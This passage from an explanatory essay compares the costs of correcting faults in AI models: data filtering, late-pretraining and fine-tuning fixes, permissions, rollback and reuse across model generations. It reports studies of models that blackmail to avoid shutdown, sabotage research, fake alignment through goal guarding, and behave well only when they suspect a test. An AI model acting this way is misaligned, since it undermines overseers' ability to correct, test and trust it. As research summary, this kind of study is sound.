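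| Permissions | A setting | Minutes | Useful work that needed the permission |
| The world | Each harmful action, one at a time | Minutes to never | Repairs can go wrong too |

### Filtering data before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make weapons. Their software searched every training document for suspicious terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search, and a small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. (For some models, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged.)

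The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about a seventh of the 20,000 chip-hours needed to train a model of this size. That share is much higher than 0.83%, presumably because the chips were idle for part of the run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, filtering cost about $5,800 and training $40,000.

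Deciding what to remove can cost more than removing it. The researchers built their list of terms from 24,453 biology documents, which are part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and they showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine needs other protection.

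Filtering is cheap only if the developer does it before training. At the same price, a frontier model that trains for 60 days on 50,000 chips would cost $144 million. Filtering at 0.83% of that would add about $1.2 million, but a developer who discovers the problem after training and starts again pays the $144 million twice.

Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. With the filter, their largest models would have needed about 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level of medical skill.

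However, filtering throws away data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing, it may be best not to filter out low-quality text at all. That result is about quality, not dangerous knowledge, but it means that a developer who removes 8% of the documents may lose something useful.

### Correcting behaviour late in pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. A model can't easily reinvent a laboratory technique it has never read about, but it can be rude or deceptive without any precise knowledge. It may even need to see bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

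*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for text about AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, while adding artificial documents about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%. The improvement carried over to scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

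These documents could be added near the end of pretraining. After the same later training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the final 1%. That final stage covered a billion tokens, which would take about 36 chip-hours, or $73, at the full run's cost per token. Having other AI models write the documents costs extra. The corrected models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on general benchmarks. The rates of bad choices come from a two-option quiz, which is a weak test of what an agent would do.

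In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing corrections from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Before the corrections began, the models were trained only on safe text. The corrections included harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers, examples of refusals and, in some versions, tags on harmful passages. The researchers also trained comparison models on safe text alone.

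With ordinary text generation, the models that started the changes 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and those that had seen only safe text were the least safe. Starting at 20% also held up best after harmless further training on mathematics. Starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that uses the tags to steer away from harmful answers. None of the choices had much effect on general ability. A developer who decides on such changes a fifth of the way through a run may therefore not have to restart it, provided the model has seen only safe text so far. However, the models were small, and the starting point also changed how much corrective data each one saw.

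### Reversing a fault with 120 examples

Developers can also correct a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset. But fine-tuning can cause faults too, such as emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broadly bad behaviour from narrowly bad data. For example, a model trained on thousands of samples of insecure code may recommend crimes to people who ask how to make money.

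In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the model on secure code. The bad behaviour had practically disappeared after 35 steps. The paper gives this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples each would make 140. Even at $100 per example, the price of an expert's judgement, 120 examples would cost only $12,000.

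Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned. But that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The OpenAI researchers caution that their result applies only to this type of fault.

Stopping training earlier may be cheaper still. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In one example, a model that was misaligned after 40 steps was not yet misaligned after 8 and already did the task well. A developer who saves copies during training can go back to an earlier one, but has to pay to test them.

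A correction can also look more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers like the code it had learned from, 0.41% were bad, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

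The remaining fault was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad data in a single training run. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o seemed well behaved on the standard questions but gave bad answers 22.3% of the time with the code-like format. A tester would notice this within a few questions, but only if they used that format. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester would need about 730 questions in the right format for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad answer, so checking the correction can take more work than making it.

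### Why models return to earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that later training is easy to undo because it uses so little data. The paper treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token, which is 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. So learning to predict a dataset is the same as learning to compress it. A model with limited capacity saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best.

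Now suppose the model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and someone adds a little new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

change in fit to D₂ / change in fit to D₁ ≈ size of D₁ / size of D₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The models of Tice and colleagues first learned from 550 billion tokens, then from about 4 billion in the main stage of later training. At that ratio, new data would disturb what the models learned in that later stage almost 140 times as much as what they learned first.

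The proof assumes the model learns from all the data at once, whereas developers train in stages. It also assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution. The argument therefore depends quite heavily on the experiments.

In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers was easier, as measured by training loss, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721).

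In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models with more good training started out better, but their performance fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with half a billion, and steeper after pretraining on 3 trillion tokens than on 2 trillion. So larger and longer-trained models did return more readily to earlier behaviour, at least in this range, but frontier models are far outside it.

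This tendency can make a fault easier or harder to correct. In the OpenAI experiment, GPT-4o's training on insecure code was small compared with everything it had learned before, so 120 examples may have been enough because they pushed the model back towards its older behaviour. If the fault comes from pretraining, the same tendency works against the correction. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies which found that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later.

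A correction may still affect a model after it seems to have worn off. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained on positive film reviews and then trained back until they scored the same as before. In one run, a model that had received 1,024 steps of the original training still gave each token of those reviews about 13% more probability than an untouched model did. Models with more of the original training were also quicker to retrain, so repeating a lost correction should take less training than making it the first time.

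Permanently removing knowledge from a finished model takes more compute. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first suppresses the knowledge in one model, then trains a new model from scratch to imitate that one. The new model never learns the suppressed knowledge. A version that needs less compute damages a copy of the old model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), then trains the copy to imitate the old model. More damage makes the removal last longer but takes more compute to repair.

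### Corrections that carry over

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to correct this fault by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

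| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on cases similar to the tests improved its test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on the advice data achieved the same test score with 1/28 as many tokens, and the model also did better in the audits. This is surprising because the advice conversations didn't involve tools or an AI agent in trouble.

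The small dataset took more care to make. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, more closely. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, so a developer who skipped this step to save money would have got almost no benefit from the rest of the work.

How well a correction generalises has a large effect on the cost, because people have to find and correct the same fault again in every situation the correction doesn't cover. Suppose a fault appears in 100 kinds of situation. A narrow correction costs $10,000 and works in one of them, so correcting them all costs $1 million. A broad correction costs $50,000 and works in 80, and correcting the other 20 separately brings the total to $250,000. The broad correction has a higher r but a much lower k. The difference in practice is probably larger, because someone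 also has to discover each situation, and will discover some of them only after an agent has done damage.

A narrow correction also makes the test less useful. After a developer trains a model on cases like those in a test, a good score is only weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The developer then needs a new test as well as a better correction.

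Kutasov and colleagues think the fault arose because the safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. When a situation was too unfamiliar, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from stories in its pretraining data. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on new stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The next correction may not generalise as well, and Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

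### Instructions and permissions

Sometimes a developer finds the cause of a fault too late to fix it in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models began to mention goblins and similar creatures for no good reason. The company traced this to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. It retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding agent.

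Adding an instruction takes minutes but leaves the fault in the model. OpenAI published a command for people who wanted to run Codex with the goblins. The model must also process the instruction on every request. A 50-token instruction adds 50 billion tokens over a billion requests, although storing intermediate results reduces the computation needed for repeated text.

Leaving a fault in place also risks spreading it. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's warning that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. The article's example, a habit of mentioning goblins, is harmless, but a habit of hiding errors could spread in the same way.

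A permission is more reliable than an instruction because it doesn't depend on the model obeying it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that permissions limit an action before it happens, while rollback deals with the effects afterwards. Taking away an agent's permission to send email stops the bad messages at once, but it also stops the useful ones. If the agent was sending 300 useful emails a day and a person needs two minutes for each, the correction adds ten hours of work a day until someone repairs the agent.

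Anthropic has studied a way to turn some pretraining corrections into a setting of this kind. The method keeps knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses in separate modules of the model, which the developer can switch off. The developer has to decide before training what belongs in these modules, but would not have to retrain the model to change who gets access to that knowledge.

### Actions that people can't undo

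Correcting an agent doesn't undo the faults it has already caused. Suppose an agent causes 40 faults a day, and each takes people half an hour to undo. If they notice after ten days, undoing the faults takes 200 hours, compared with 20 if they notice after one day. Correcting the agent through training costs the same in both cases.

An agent's actions are easiest to undo inside its own workspace. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and computing environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back an agent's context but only some of its changes to the outside world. It calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much.

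Restoring a checkpoint can make matters worse. If an agent pays a supplier and then makes a mistake, and the operator restores it to a point before the payment, it may pay again unless the system has kept a separate record of the payment. Some experimental systems keep such a record. Others store a compensating action for each change, such as a refund for a payment, but this works only if such an action exists and the outside service accepts it.

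Few agents have these protections. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability among continuously running agents, and that even fewer could roll back outside effects such as payments and deletions. In the vast majority of the systems it covered, people who discovered that an agent had acted on false information could not trace which decisions needed repair.

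If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, about 3 of the 400 faults in the ten-day example cannot be undone. Those three may cost more than the other 397 together. Their r in the formula is the whole loss, which can be reduced only by stopping the action beforehand.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it for everyone in an afternoon, but once it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. This is a strong reason to pay for filtering before releasing an open model, even if later training would be a cheaper way to correct a closed one.

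### What the next model can reuse

Companies replace their models often, so the value of a correction depends partly on how much of it can be reused. Data and knowledge are the easiest to reuse. A list of dangerous terms, a filtered dataset, a set of advice conversations or an explanation of what caused the fault can all help with the next model. If a $200,000 collection of documents is used for five generations of models, it costs $40,000 per generation.

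The changes to the weights are harder to carry over to a new version of the model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) notes that small add-on modules fitted to one version of a model perform much worse on the next. It proposes a way to train modules that still work after an update. This method improved performance by up to 30% compared with reusing ordinary modules on the updated model.

Developers can sometimes copy the changes from fine-tuning to a newer model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts the weights of an original model from those of its fine-tuned version and adds the difference to the newer one. This needs no further training, and the resulting model often performed about as well as a fine-tuned version of the newer model. The method suits successive versions with the same structure. Good scores on ordinary tasks don't prove that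 a safety correction has also carried over.

With each new training run, the developer has to pay again for computing, for testing the corrected model and for redoing any part of the correction that fails to transfer. Old data may also need revision. Training on chat conversations did not teach Claude 4 how to behave as an agent, so a dataset can become inadequate just because people start using the model for a different kind of work.

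### Systems that resist correction

A system may not stay passive while people repair it. In the blackmail tests, the fault was itself an attempt to prevent a change that the company had approved. A system that accepts correction lets people retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, and behaves the same way whether or not they are checking the result. People then only have to make the correction and run an ordinary test.

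A system that resists correction could interfere with the work or pretend to have been corrected. Tice and colleagues discuss goal guarding, in which a model recognises that it is in training and acts as its developers want to keep its own preferences. They suggest that starting later training from a well-behaved model might reduce this risk, but they have not tested the idea.

If a correction costs $10,000 and checking it takes 3,000 clean trials at $10 each, the total is $40,000. If the model suspects a test in 96% of trials and behaves perfectly whenever it does, the same assurance takes 75,000 trials and the total rises to $760,000. Delays would add to the cost, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. So it can be worth paying a lot early on for a system that doesn't resist correction, because every later correction depends on this.
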